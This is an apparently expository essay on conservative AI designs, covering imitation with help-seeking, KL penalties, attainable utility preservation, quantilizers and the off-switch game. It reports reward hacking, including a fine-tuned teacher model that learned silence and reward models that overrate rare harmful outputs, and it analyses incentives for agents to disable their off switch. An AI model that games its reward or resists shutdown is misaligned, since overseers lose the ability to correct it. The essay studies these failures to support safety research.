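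The imitator can do far better than these limits. In a toy test, it took over from a travel agency employee who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client, the employee includes each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are about half a million possible models of the employee. A client leaves once the recommendations look clearly different from what the employee would have sent.

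Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left. Three steps in eight call for a recommendation, and the imitator asked for help on about 4% of those. The theoretical limit on the sum of θ³ at these settings is about 2 × 10^50. The test favoured the method, however, because the employee was certain to match one of the models.

### Departing from the person at a price

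Strict imitation gives up any chance of doing better than the person. A KL penalty relaxes it by letting the agent depart from a trusted policy π₀ when the expected gain is large enough. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) uses a standard form of this rule, in which the probability of action a is proportional to

π₀(a) × exp(u(a)/τ)

where u(a) is the estimated reward and τ is the strength of the penalty. As τ grows, the agent becomes a pure imitator. As τ shrinks towards zero, it simply takes the action with the highest estimate.

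If the overnight agent scores the options by their even-odds averages, then with τ at 10 it stays very close to the person's habits, taking D 70% of the time, C 26%, and A and B about 2% each. With τ at 1, it takes C 53% of the time, A 32% and D 15%, for an average of 70.6 under H1 and 25.3 under H2. It takes D most often only while τ is above about 2. The agent still needs a prior to compute the scores, but the penalty limits how much its behaviour depends on that prior.

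*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a theoretical reason to allow some departure from the trusted person's behaviour. It proves that an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can benefit from a flawed proxy reward, even one that would lead a very capable maximizer to catastrophe.

The choice of distance measure affects which actions the agent can take. Under a KL limit, the agent can't take an action that the trusted person never takes, because giving it any probability makes the KL divergence infinite. A limit on total variation distance, which measures how much probability the agent has moved from some actions to others, doesn't rule out such actions. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest estimated reward. If the overnight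 agent could move nine percentage points, it would shift all of B's probability to A, even if the person had never taken A.

### When the trusted policy is only a model of the person

Developers who fine-tune language models with a KL penalty measure the distance from a base model, which learned to predict what people write, rather than from an actual person. Cohen and colleagues show that this substitution can undo the protection of staying close to a trusted person's behaviour.

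Suppose model 2 is now the correct one, so the person never takes A. A Bayesian imitator that gives both models equal weight takes A 0.5% of the time. An agent that always takes A then has a KL divergence of ln 200, or about 5.3 nats, from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the actual person. The imitator has to give A some probability because it can't yet rule out that the person takes A, and a reward-seeking agent can exploit that.

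More data would settle the choice between these two models, but Cohen and colleagues prove that no amount of data solves the problem in new situations. They consider an idealized imitator whose models are all the computer programs that could generate the person's behaviour, with shorter programs getting more weight. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any program that fits the person's behaviour so far, and any event that is easy to describe and has never happened.
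2. Write a second program that matches the first until the event occurs, and from then on pursues the agent's reward function as effectively as it can.
3. Both programs fit the record equally well, so the data leave their relative odds unchanged. The second is longer only by what it takes to describe the event, the reward function, a target level of reward and a search routine. If that comes to 20 bits, the second program keeps about a millionth of the weight of the first.
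4. Once the event occurs, the agent can follow the second program completely. The total cost is about 20 bits, or 14 nats, no matter how long it continues.

An agent with a budget of that size only has to wait for a simple event that has never happened before. With more training data, some simple events are no longer unprecedented, but Cohen and colleagues also prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

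The cautious imitator from 2022 fixes this in theory. As long as the correct model is among those it keeps, it never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is therefore within the same limit of the person. In the example, the imitator gives A a probability of zero, so a policy that always takes A has infinite KL divergence from the imitator, as it should.

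The repair requires an agent that can decline to act, because when the kept models disagree completely, every action has a probability of zero and no policy fits within the budget. The agent then has to ask for help. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for large models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step towards one, but they hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility.

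### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To see whether anything like this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student, played by another model, Mixtral. The teacher's reward for each student reply was a score from 0 to 1 for how positive the reply sounded. Mixtral was also the base model, and the teacher had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

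With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned a reward of 0.5 because an empty reply counted as neutral. The teacher used much of its budget early to establish the silence, and continuing it used very little. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty replies. With 10 nats, it did much the same but less consistently.

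A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the fine-tuned teacher was further from real people than from the base model that imitates them. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the base model's teacher over the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and over the 20-nat teacher 89%.

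Longer conversations with the same total divergence budget didn't weaken the effect. The teacher with a 10-nat budget was silent about as often as before, and the one with a 20-nat budget was silent more often. A developer who looks only at the average divergence per word would therefore miss the problem.

The experiment supports one part of the theory, that a base model gives simple but unnatural behaviour enough probability for an agent to exploit it. It doesn't test whether policies with nearly the highest possible reward are generally simple, and a silent teacher is much less serious than a catastrophe. The base model also isn't a true Bayesian imitator.

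### Rare actions and errors in the reward

A KL penalty can be unsafe even with an exact copy of the trusted policy if the reward model is wrong about rare actions. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask when a low training error guarantees low regret. They call a training distribution safe if every reward model with an average error below ε on it leads to a policy with regret below a limit L.

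If the data cover every action in every state, and the trusted policy is not already the best under the penalized true reward, then a small enough ε guarantees that the final policy has less regret than the trusted one. But the required ε can be impractically small. Without a penalty, it shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest state-action pair in the data. For a fixed ε, many realistic distributions are unsafe, with or without a penalty. In RLHF, the distribution is unsafe if every state has some bad action that is sufficiently unlikely under the trusted policy.

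Suppose the trusted person takes a harmful action once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 20τ compared with everything else. This adds only 0.00002τ to the average error, but in the KL formula it multiplies the action's probability by e²⁰, or about 485 million, before rescaling. The agent then takes the action 99.8% of the time. This happens because the penalty on an action grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, while a mistake about the action affects the average error in proportion to the action's probability.

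Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives the example of a chatbot that has learned to refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer with cat emojis in place of spaces would almost never appear in the training data, so the reward model could rate it highly with hardly any increase in error. Fluri also stresses that this is a worst-case analysis. It shows that some reward model with low training error leads to high regret, but not how often real training would produce one, and deep learning usually does better than its worst case.

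Some researchers correct the reward model instead of restraining the policy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model fine-tuned to give low estimates. Policies that optimized an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty, but those that optimized the pessimistic one did better without it. This suggests that in those tests the penalty had mainly been compensating for actions the ordinary model overrated. This kind of pessimism still requires some indication of which estimates are too high, and feedback can't provide that when it can't tell the candidate reward functions apart.

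### A pessimist with a mentor

An agent can also use a trusted person's performance as a minimum standard and try to do better. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that applies maximin to its models of the world. It selects models from the most probable down until their combined probability reaches β, then plans for the worst of them.

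Such an agent would be reluctant to try anything new, so it can hand a decision to a mentor. At each step, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world. If that amount exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero, the mentor acts. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking the mentor approaches zero.

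The main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has never happened before, even if its designers don't know how to describe the event. The proof compares the true world with a hypothetical one that is identical until the event occurs and gives zero reward from then on, so no earlier observation can distinguish the two. If β is high enough, the hypothetical world stays among the models the agent plans for, and causing the event therefore has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or lets the mentor decide.

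This is nearly the same construction that made the KL penalty fail. Both use a hypothesis that agrees with all the evidence until something new happens. An agent penalised for departing from its base model can exploit such a hypothesis, whereas an agent that plans for the worst case responds to it by avoiding the new event.

The guarantee requires extreme pessimism, though. If the true world has a prior weight of 1% and its twin has a prior weight of 0.001%, we need a β of 0.9999999 to be 99% sure of avoiding the event.

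The agent can do better than its mentor. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one worth 1 and the other 1/2. In the long run, the agent chooses the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. But it can do this only because it observes its rewards. The overnight agent doesn't observe the rewards that matter, so its world-models would have to include H1 and H2 as assumptions. With even odds on H1 and H2 and a β of 0.95, it would keep both and take D. It would never ask, because the person's own policy is worth at most 44.5.

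Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that guarantees of this type have another weakness, which is that they compare the agent with the mentor from whatever state the agent has reached. An agent that has done irreparable damage counts as a success if the mentor could do no better from there. Their own method compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same initial state and never makes the agent's mistakes.

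### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) keeps an agent close to what would happen if it did nothing, without using a trusted person at all. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose it for designers who can't list a reasonable set of reward functions. The designer specifies one main reward function, which may be wrong, and some auxiliary ones, which can be random. The agent then maximizes

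R(s, a) − λ × [sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|] / [sum over i of Qᵢ(s, nothing)]

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could still earn under auxiliary function i after taking action a, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a robot that stands still could later earn 10 under one auxiliary function and 8 under another. If it shoves a crate into a corner, these become 4 and 8. The change is 6 out of 18, so with λ at 0.67 the shove costs about 0.22.

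Turner and colleagues reason that breaking things interferes with most goals, probably including the correct one. If the agent preserves its ability to pursue many goals, its designers can correct the reward function later, before lasting damage is done.

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise, an agent about to be switched off could disable the switch without penalty, since staying on only increases what it can achieve. At each step, the penalty also compares acting with doing nothing from that point. If it instead used a world in which the agent had never acted as the comparison, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt might collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

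In five small grid worlds, an AUP agent with 30 random auxiliary functions completed its task without side effects wherever this was possible, and let itself be switched off in the fifth. An ordinary agent failed in three. In one grid, as few as five random functions were enough. However, a version of AUP without a model of the environment failed the off-switch test because it compared only the next step and missed most of the long-term effect.

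*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in a much larger game, where an agent can disturb growing patterns of cells by walking past. It used a single auxiliary reward function, which a neural network derived from random exploration. In the most chaotic of four tasks, AUP caused 39% of the side effects that a standard agent did and earned 11% more reward. In another task, it caused 63% of the standard agent's side effects and earned less reward. Setting the penalty weight λ too high made the agent stop moving.

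*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) identifies three limitations of the original method: the designer has to calculate the auxiliary values, has no principled way to choose λ, and has no guarantee of how often something will go wrong. The paper's new method accepts any kind of score from a group of overseers, and it raises λ after harmful outcomes and lowers it after harmless ones.

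Neither method would help much with the overnight job. AUP relies on designers noticing a mistake and correcting it, and Overman and Bayati's method needs somebody to observe the harm, but nobody could tell from the morning report that anything needed correcting. AUP may still rule out actions with large effects, but it can't compare two actions that leave the agent's future abilities equally intact. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) adds that AUP protects the agent's own options, which may not be the ones that matter to other people.

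### Limits of the person being copied

An imitator can do only about as well as the person it copies. For the overnight agent, imitation is dominated by D, the best cautious option and the person's most common choice. D yields 45 under both H1 and H2, and the person's average is lower under each. But the agent has to rely on H1 and H2 to work this out, and the main attraction of imitation was that it didn't require a list of candidate reward functions.

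Methods that try to outperform the trusted person face the same difficulty. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes an imitator that explores where it is uncertain, to try to surpass the expert. The paper again uses a set of possible reward functions to define what counts as better. Cohen and colleagues accept a limit of this kind. They expect their repaired KL penalty to allow decently superhuman performance, but not the best that an advanced agent could achieve.

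Imitators also inherit people's faults. The trusted person takes A on one night in a hundred and, if H2 is true, earns nothing on those nights. An imitator can't tell whether this is a lapse or good judgement about something it doesn't understand, so it copies A at the same rate. The company already lives with this rate of error, which is a reasonable defence of imitation for one agent in the person's old job. The defence is weaker for thousands of copies that share the same fault, or for an agent whose speed or position makes a familiar lapse more harmful. The theory of KL penalties requires only that the person can be trusted to avoid certain disasters, not that they are a good model in other respects.

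The assumption that the correct model is in the prior is harder to defend. Cohen and colleagues call it a main weakness of their results on imitation, along with the need to choose α well, which requires estimating the correct model's prior weight. Suppose the trusted person never takes B on the last night of the month, when it would disrupt the accounts. If neither of the agent's models includes this exception, both still give B a probability of at least 9% on that night. The agent then takes B about as often as usual and is no more likely to ask for help, because it asks only when its models disagree.

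Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the Bayesian prior with the assumption that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Their agent asks for help when a situation is unlike those it has seen. It never observes its rewards, so its guarantee holds for every reward function that satisfies the assumption. The approach therefore works well when feedback can't distinguish the hypotheses, provided that the true reward doesn't change abruptly between situations that look alike, as it does on the last night of the month.

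They also prove that similarity alone isn't enough. In general, an agent either keeps asking the mentor for help at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in some environment. It can become self-sufficient only if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, so it still needs some assumption about what the mentor might do.

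## Optimizing only mildly

A KL penalty limits how far an agent departs from the trusted person on average, so a rare action can still become vastly more likely. A quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become. It ranks the person's possible actions by estimated reward, keeps the best-scoring fraction q of what the person would do, and samples from that fraction in proportion to how often the person takes each action. It imitates the person when q is 1 and approaches a maximizer restricted to things the person sometimes does as q shrinks towards 0. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the design, and MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes it as a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer.

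At even odds, the overnight options score 50 for A, 47.5 for C, 45 for D and 30 for B. The trusted person picks A 1% of the time and C 20% of the time, so the top 10% of their choices is made up of 1 percentage point of A and 9 of C. The agent therefore picks A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time, and averages 64 under H1 and 31.5 under H2.

### A limit on every action

Write π₀(a) for the probability that the person takes action a, and Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability. The quantilizer keeps at most all of π₀(a) and then divides by q, so Q(a) can't exceed π₀(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Then

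sum of Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of π₀(a)c(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the person's. The designer doesn't need to know what the cost is, only that the person rarely incurs it.

Suppose A does damage worth 10,000 that neither hypothesis includes. The person's expected damage is 100 a night, the 10% quantilizer's is 1,000, and a maximizer's is 10,000. Lowering q from 1 to 0.01 raises the average score only from 44.2 to 50 but multiplies the expected damage by 100. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls quantilization risky because lowering q seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

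No other policy with the same protection has a higher expected score than the quantilizer. The quantilizer raises the probability of the best-scoring actions to the limit and never takes the rest. A policy that exceeds the limit on some action loses the protection if all the harm comes from that action. According to a comment on *Explained Simply Quantilizers*, this optimality theorem is the important part of Taylor's work, since RLHF already keeps policies near a base policy.

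A quantilizer can behave very differently from an agent trained with a KL penalty. A 10% quantilizer's policy has a KL divergence of at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, from the person's. An agent limited only by that divergence could take A about 64% of the time. If the person takes some harmful action once in a million times, the quantilizer takes it at most once in 100,000, even if the reward model badly overrates it.

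A simpler procedure with the same limit is for the agent to draw ten actions from the person's distribution and take the best-scoring one. An action can be chosen only if it is among the ten draws, so it can't become more than ten times as likely. The overnight agent would take A 9.6% of the time, C 81% and D 9.5%, averaging 62.4 under H1 and 32.6 under H2.

A quantilizer still needs a prior to rank the options, but small changes in the prior affect its choices less than a maximizer's. Raising the probability of H1 from 46% to 47% switches a maximizer from C to A, but only raises a quantilizer's chance of taking A from 0% to 10%.

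### When the score underrates something

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides the true reward into the score the designer wrote down and a remainder that the designer left out. Suppose the remainder averages at least −k under the person's behaviour and never exceeds c. The quantilizer's expected true reward is then at least

(its expected score) − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

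If the score never underrates an action, c is 0 and the bound is Taylor's guarantee. Otherwise the last term can make the bound useless. Under H2, the even-odds score overrates A by 50 and C by 12.5 but underrates B by 30. These errors nearly cancel in the person's behaviour, where the remainder averages −0.3. The quantilizer keeps A and C and discards B, so the errors no longer cancel. With q at 0.1, the formula guarantees only about −225, although the agent averages 31.5.

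Carey also shows that if the remainder has a lower limit but no upper limit, either pure imitation or pure maximization gives the best guarantee. If it has neither limit, only imitation gives any guarantee. A quantilizer therefore defends well against a score that leaves out harms, but poorly against one that leaves out the reason for much of what the person does.

Carey tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. A car was supposed to reach a finish line but scored points for its displacement to the right. A hopping robot scored points for leaning forward. In a pinball game, the agent received the game's own score, but the true reward was that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. People supplied between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations per task.

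Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the score in all three tasks, and the quantilizers earned more true reward than it did. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 also clearly beat imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers had only a sample of the person's behaviour and learned an approximation of its top-scoring part, which may explain some of the gap. The experiments are decent evidence that quantilizing is better than maximizing a bad score, but weak evidence that it is better than imitation.

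A quantilizer for a harder job is more difficult to build. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions would come from, and LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one participant called training a quantilizer an open problem.

### Many choices in a row

The factor of 1/q applies to each choice. If the harm from different nights simply adds up, the total is still at most ten times the person's. The total can be much larger if the harm comes from a combination of choices.

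Suppose taking A on two consecutive nights destroys both copies of a backup. The chance of this on a given pair of nights is one in 10,000 for the person and one in 100 for the 10% quantilizer. If the disaster instead takes five nights of A in a row, the quantilizer is 100,000 times as likely as the person to cause it. Over n independent choices, this factor can reach (1/q)ⁿ. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

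The designer can restore the limit of ten for a whole 30-night month by making the nightly choices milder, which requires a q of 0.1^(1/30), or about 93%. The agent then drops only the worst 7% of the person's choices, all of which are B, and its average score is 45.3. The person scores 44.2 and the nightly 10% quantilizer scores 47.75, so more than two thirds of the improvement is lost.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm that chooses a policy for the whole MDP rather than treating each step as a fresh decision. The reward function includes the unknown cost as a penalty. This approach generalizes the case of repeated games with independent costs. To cover the lost backups, the designer would have to include the previous night's choice in the state.

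### Choosing at random among good states

Everitt and colleagues adapted quantilization to an agent that has a faulty reward signal and no trusted person to copy. The agent explores until it has visited all n states, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. In their bound, q is the number of corrupt states, not the fraction of behaviour the agent keeps.

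They keep the easy-world assumptions from their result about Bayesian agents, including that, for every δ, at least a share 1 − δ of the states have a true reward of δ or more. About (1 − δ)n states or more then pass the threshold. In the worst case, q of these are corrupt and worth nothing, while the others are worth at least δ. The agent's expected reward per step is therefore at least

δ × [1 − q/((1 − δ)n)]

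A higher threshold promises more reward from an honest state but leaves fewer honest states to dilute the corrupt ones. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/n), which limits the average regret to

1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

This is about 0.06 if 0.1% of the states are corrupt, 0.19 if 1% are, and 0.53 if 10% are. With two corrupt states among 100, it is about 0.26, compared with 0.99 for the Bayesian agent.

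Randomizing helps because errors tend to fall on the states the agent most prefers. It would achieve nothing if errors fell on states at random. Everitt and colleagues compare the randomizing agent to a version of the sorting algorithm Quicksort that shuffles its input first, so that no particular input can reliably make it slow.

The agent also has to randomize over states rather than actions. Many reinforcement learners use softmax, which takes actions with higher estimated value more often, or ε-greedy, which takes the action with the highest estimated value except for an occasional random one. Suppose one action leads to an uncorrupted state with a reward just under 1, and 99 others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Softmax and ε-greedy agents spend nearly all their time in the corrupt state, because nearly every action leads there and its observed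 reward is slightly higher. The quantilizing agent picks at random between the two states, so it chooses the uncorrupted one half the time. That result depends on how the designer divides the environment into states. If the model split the corrupt state into ten, the agent would choose a corrupt state ten times in eleven.

In a small experiment, agents moved around a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, a few goal tiles were worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. Everitt and colleagues ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. Average true rewards were as follows:

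| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, ε-greedy | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning, softmax | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Good states are rare on this grid, so the regret bound doesn't apply. Choosing evenly among the corrupt tile and the goals would give about 0.45 with one goal, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The actual results are close to this with two and four goals but lower with one, especially at the highest threshold. Results also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 0.3 to 0.45 for two and four goals, so an owner who gets only one run can't be sure which tile the agent will settle on.

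In most real tasks an agent can't get much reward by staying in one place. Sampling among high-scoring policies isn't enough, because they might all collect their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore have the agent sample among policies that draw reward from separate sets of states. This version has a weaker bound, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use. They speculate that it would help in the boat race, where going in circles scored only about 20% more than winning. By giving up that 20%, an agent could choose among many winning policies.

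A threshold on observed reward doesn't help the overnight agent, because all four options produce the same report and so all pass or all fail. If they pass, the agent chooses each a quarter of the time and averages 51.25 under H1 and 35 under H2.

### Aiming for enough

A satisficer accepts any option whose expected reward reaches a set level. It guarantees that level of expected reward, by its own estimates, but no more. With the level at 45, the overnight agent could take A, C or D, and it could take A every night, as a maximizer would. MIRI describes a more worrying version of this problem, in which a satisficer builds a maximizer because that is an effective way to reach the required level. A quantilizer is less likely to build one, provided the trusted person would rarely hand decisions over to a maximizer.

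An aspiration-based agent tries to hit a target score instead of exceeding it. This removes the incentive to push the score higher, but many policies can have the same score. Suppose the overnight agent aims for an average of exactly 46. It can take D 60% of the time and C 40%, which scores 51 under H1 and 41 under H2. It can also take A 80% of the time and B 20%, which scores 80 and 12. Both policies hit the target, so the designer needs another rule to choose between them. If that rule is to stay near a trusted person's habits, it provides most of the protection.

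### Stopping before the reward turns

An agent can also optimize as usual but stop partway. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* shows when to stop if the proxy reward is known to be roughly right. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being good when people make it a target.

The argument uses visit frequencies, as the linear program for maximin did. The possible frequencies form a many-dimensional solid with flat sides, and each reward function points in some direction through it. Moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward, as long as the angle between the two rewards' directions is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the agent reaches a side of the solid and has to move along it. The proxy keeps rising, but the new direction may lower the true reward.

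If the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, the agent can't lower it by moving in a direction less than 90° − θ from the proxy. Beyond that limit, some reward function within θ of the proxy would fall. The angle between the agent's direction and the proxy never shrinks along the steepest path, so the agent can stop when it first reaches the limit, which is the last point where it can be sure the true reward has only improved.

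The rule can forfeit a lot of reward, and the visit frequencies and θ take a lot of computation. The post recommends it mainly where avoiding a decline matters much more than doing well. One commenter gives the example of an agent that plays *Super Mario* and scores points for moving right. Early progress also makes falling into a pit more likely, so a rule that allowed for a reward for falling would stop before the first obstacle. Another replied that a limit on the angle excludes rewards so opposed to the proxy. The outcome then depends heavily on the choice of θ, and nobody in the discussion had a good way to find it.

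Another commenter objected that Goodhart's law concerns proxies that fail completely outside familiar conditions. For example, when officials paid for dead snakes, people started farming snakes, and the payments no longer reflected what the officials wanted. Someone who replied accepted that the angle gives every state and action equal weight, so two rewards can agree on everything people ordinarily do and still have a large angle between them. A designer who estimates θ from ordinary behaviour would then get too small a value.

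With H1 and H2, the rule stops the agent immediately. In the space of choice frequencies, the even-odds score is about 22 degrees from H1 and 143 degrees from H2. An agent that takes H2 seriously can't be sure that any step in the direction of the score is an improvement, so it keeps its starting policy.

### Whether mildness is worth its price

Limited optimization relies on the idea that an agent needs more optimization to discover reward hacking than to discover the desired behaviour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, expects the method to reduce performance significantly, because a mild optimizer plans and acts less well everywhere, including where its reward is correct. The paper doesn't expect the benefit to justify this loss.

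*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, from March 2026, argues that with a fixed objective based on outcomes, avoiding catastrophe requires limiting a very capable agent. In its model, the true reward gives each outcome a value from −1 to 1. The designer conveys a proxy for it, and the agent, which knows its environment, picks the policy that maximizes the proxy. The paper compares the result with two baselines:

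- The best policy chosen without any information about the environment or the reward. A robot with an untrained network, for instance, would fall over and lie there.
- The best result from maximizing a reward function that carries no information about the true one. A superintelligent robot might rearrange the world to suit it, and the true value would typically be close to zero.

A result is catastrophic if its value falls below some threshold V between these baselines. The main theorem says that to stay above V, the proxy must carry at least

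(1/p) × KL(V ‖ V₀)

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the largest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome. V₀ is the average value from the uninformative reward function plus half its standard deviation, and the KL term compares two coins that land heads with probabilities V and V₀. The factor 1/p arises because a safe outcome is no use if the agent can't reach it, so the proxy has to identify many alternatives.

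According to the paper, the required information would be prohibitive for an advanced coding agent, where describing one outcome might take terabytes and the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of them. But the formula can give a much smaller number. If V is 0.5, V₀ is 0.01 and p is one in a million, it gives 2.3 million bits, less than many photographs take up. The KL term depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how much data it takes to describe one. The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. An extension allows for groups of similar outcomes that share a value, but the paper argues that these groups could be just as hard to reach.

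A second theorem, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law, supports optimizing only mildly. The agent now starts from an even mixture of the best uninformed policies and maximizes λ times the proxy minus its policy's KL divergence from that mixture. If those uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value, then for any limit in bits, however small, there is some proxy within the limit and some positive λ that let the agent do better than the uninformed baseline. The theorem gives no method for finding the right λ and doesn't guarantee that one exists for every flawed proxy.

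Slight optimization changes the expected true reward by about λ times the covariance between the proxy and the true reward under the starting policy, so it helps if actions that score well also tend to be good. If the overnight agent starts from the trusted person's habits and uses the even-odds score, this covariance is about 71 under H1 and −28 under H2. The average is positive, and Goldilocks' Law concerns averages of this kind. But if H2 is true, even the slightest optimization lowers the expected true reward.

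*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) illustrates both possibilities with a model that has five possible outputs. When the score overrates rare, poor outputs, the true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67 as optimization increases, then falls to 0.40. When the score overrates the most common output, which is worthless, the true reward falls from the start. Mild optimization protects against scoring errors that matter only under strong optimization, but does little about errors in how the score rates ordinary behaviour.

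Both sides agree that optimizing mildly gives up some value. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also says that limiting an AI's capabilities limits the value it can produce, and calls reducing the risk without that sacrifice an open problem. The two sides disagree partly about whether a designer can have both strong optimization and safety. In the overnight job, the loss looks small in advance, since the 10% quantilizer scores only 2.25 points less than A at even odds. If H2 is true, however, the quantilizer earns 12.4 less per night than the person whose habits it started from.

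## Deferring to people

Unlike a mild optimizer, which still makes the decision itself, a deferring agent leaves the decision to a person, or acts but lets a person stop it. Letting people stop the agent is hard to arrange, because an agent with almost any goal achieves less once it is switched off. Much of the theory is therefore about when an agent has a reason to leave its off switch alone.

### The off-switch game

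Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled this as a game between a person and an agent. The agent tries to maximize the person's reward, but it is unsure of U, the value to that person of an action it has in mind. It has three possible moves:

- *Act at once*, bypassing the switch, for a reward of U.
- *Switch itself off*, for a reward of 0.
- *Propose the action and wait.* The person either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches the agent off, for 0.

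Without the person, the most the agent can expect is the larger of E[U] and 0, where E is the average over its beliefs. Now suppose it waits, and the person knows U and chooses sensibly. The action goes ahead only if U is positive, so the reward is max(U, 0). The gain from deferring is therefore

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, because max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0. It is positive whenever the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information can't, on average, make a decision worse.

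Suppose a software update is worth 10 or −6 with equal probability. Acting at once averages 2 and waiting for a person to decide averages 5, so waiting gains 3. An agent that is 99% sure the update is worth 10 gains only 0.06 by waiting, and even a slight disruption to the person would outweigh that.

The person's mistakes matter more as the agent becomes surer. At even odds, waiting is better than acting if the person judges the update correctly more than 62.5% of the time. If the agent is 99% sure, the person must be right more than 99.4% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a clear task and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. They analysed one simple kind of human error, with normally distributed beliefs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis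 of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

A designer could strengthen the incentive to wait by making the agent less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the extra uncertainty makes the agent less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

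### Why the gain disappears

In the overnight example, a person who knew which hypothesis was true would choose A under H1 and B under H2. At even odds, deferring to that person would average 80, compared with 50 for taking A.

If H1 and H2 are indistinguishable, a person must be equally likely to stop the agent under both. If people were more likely to stop it under H2, an attempt to stop it would be evidence for H2, and the hypotheses would no longer predict the same feedback.

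Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the agent in the off-switch game gains nothing by waiting for a person whose choice is unrelated to U. If the person allows the action with a fixed probability k, waiting is worth k × E[U], which can't exceed the larger of E[U], the value of acting, and 0, the value of switching off.

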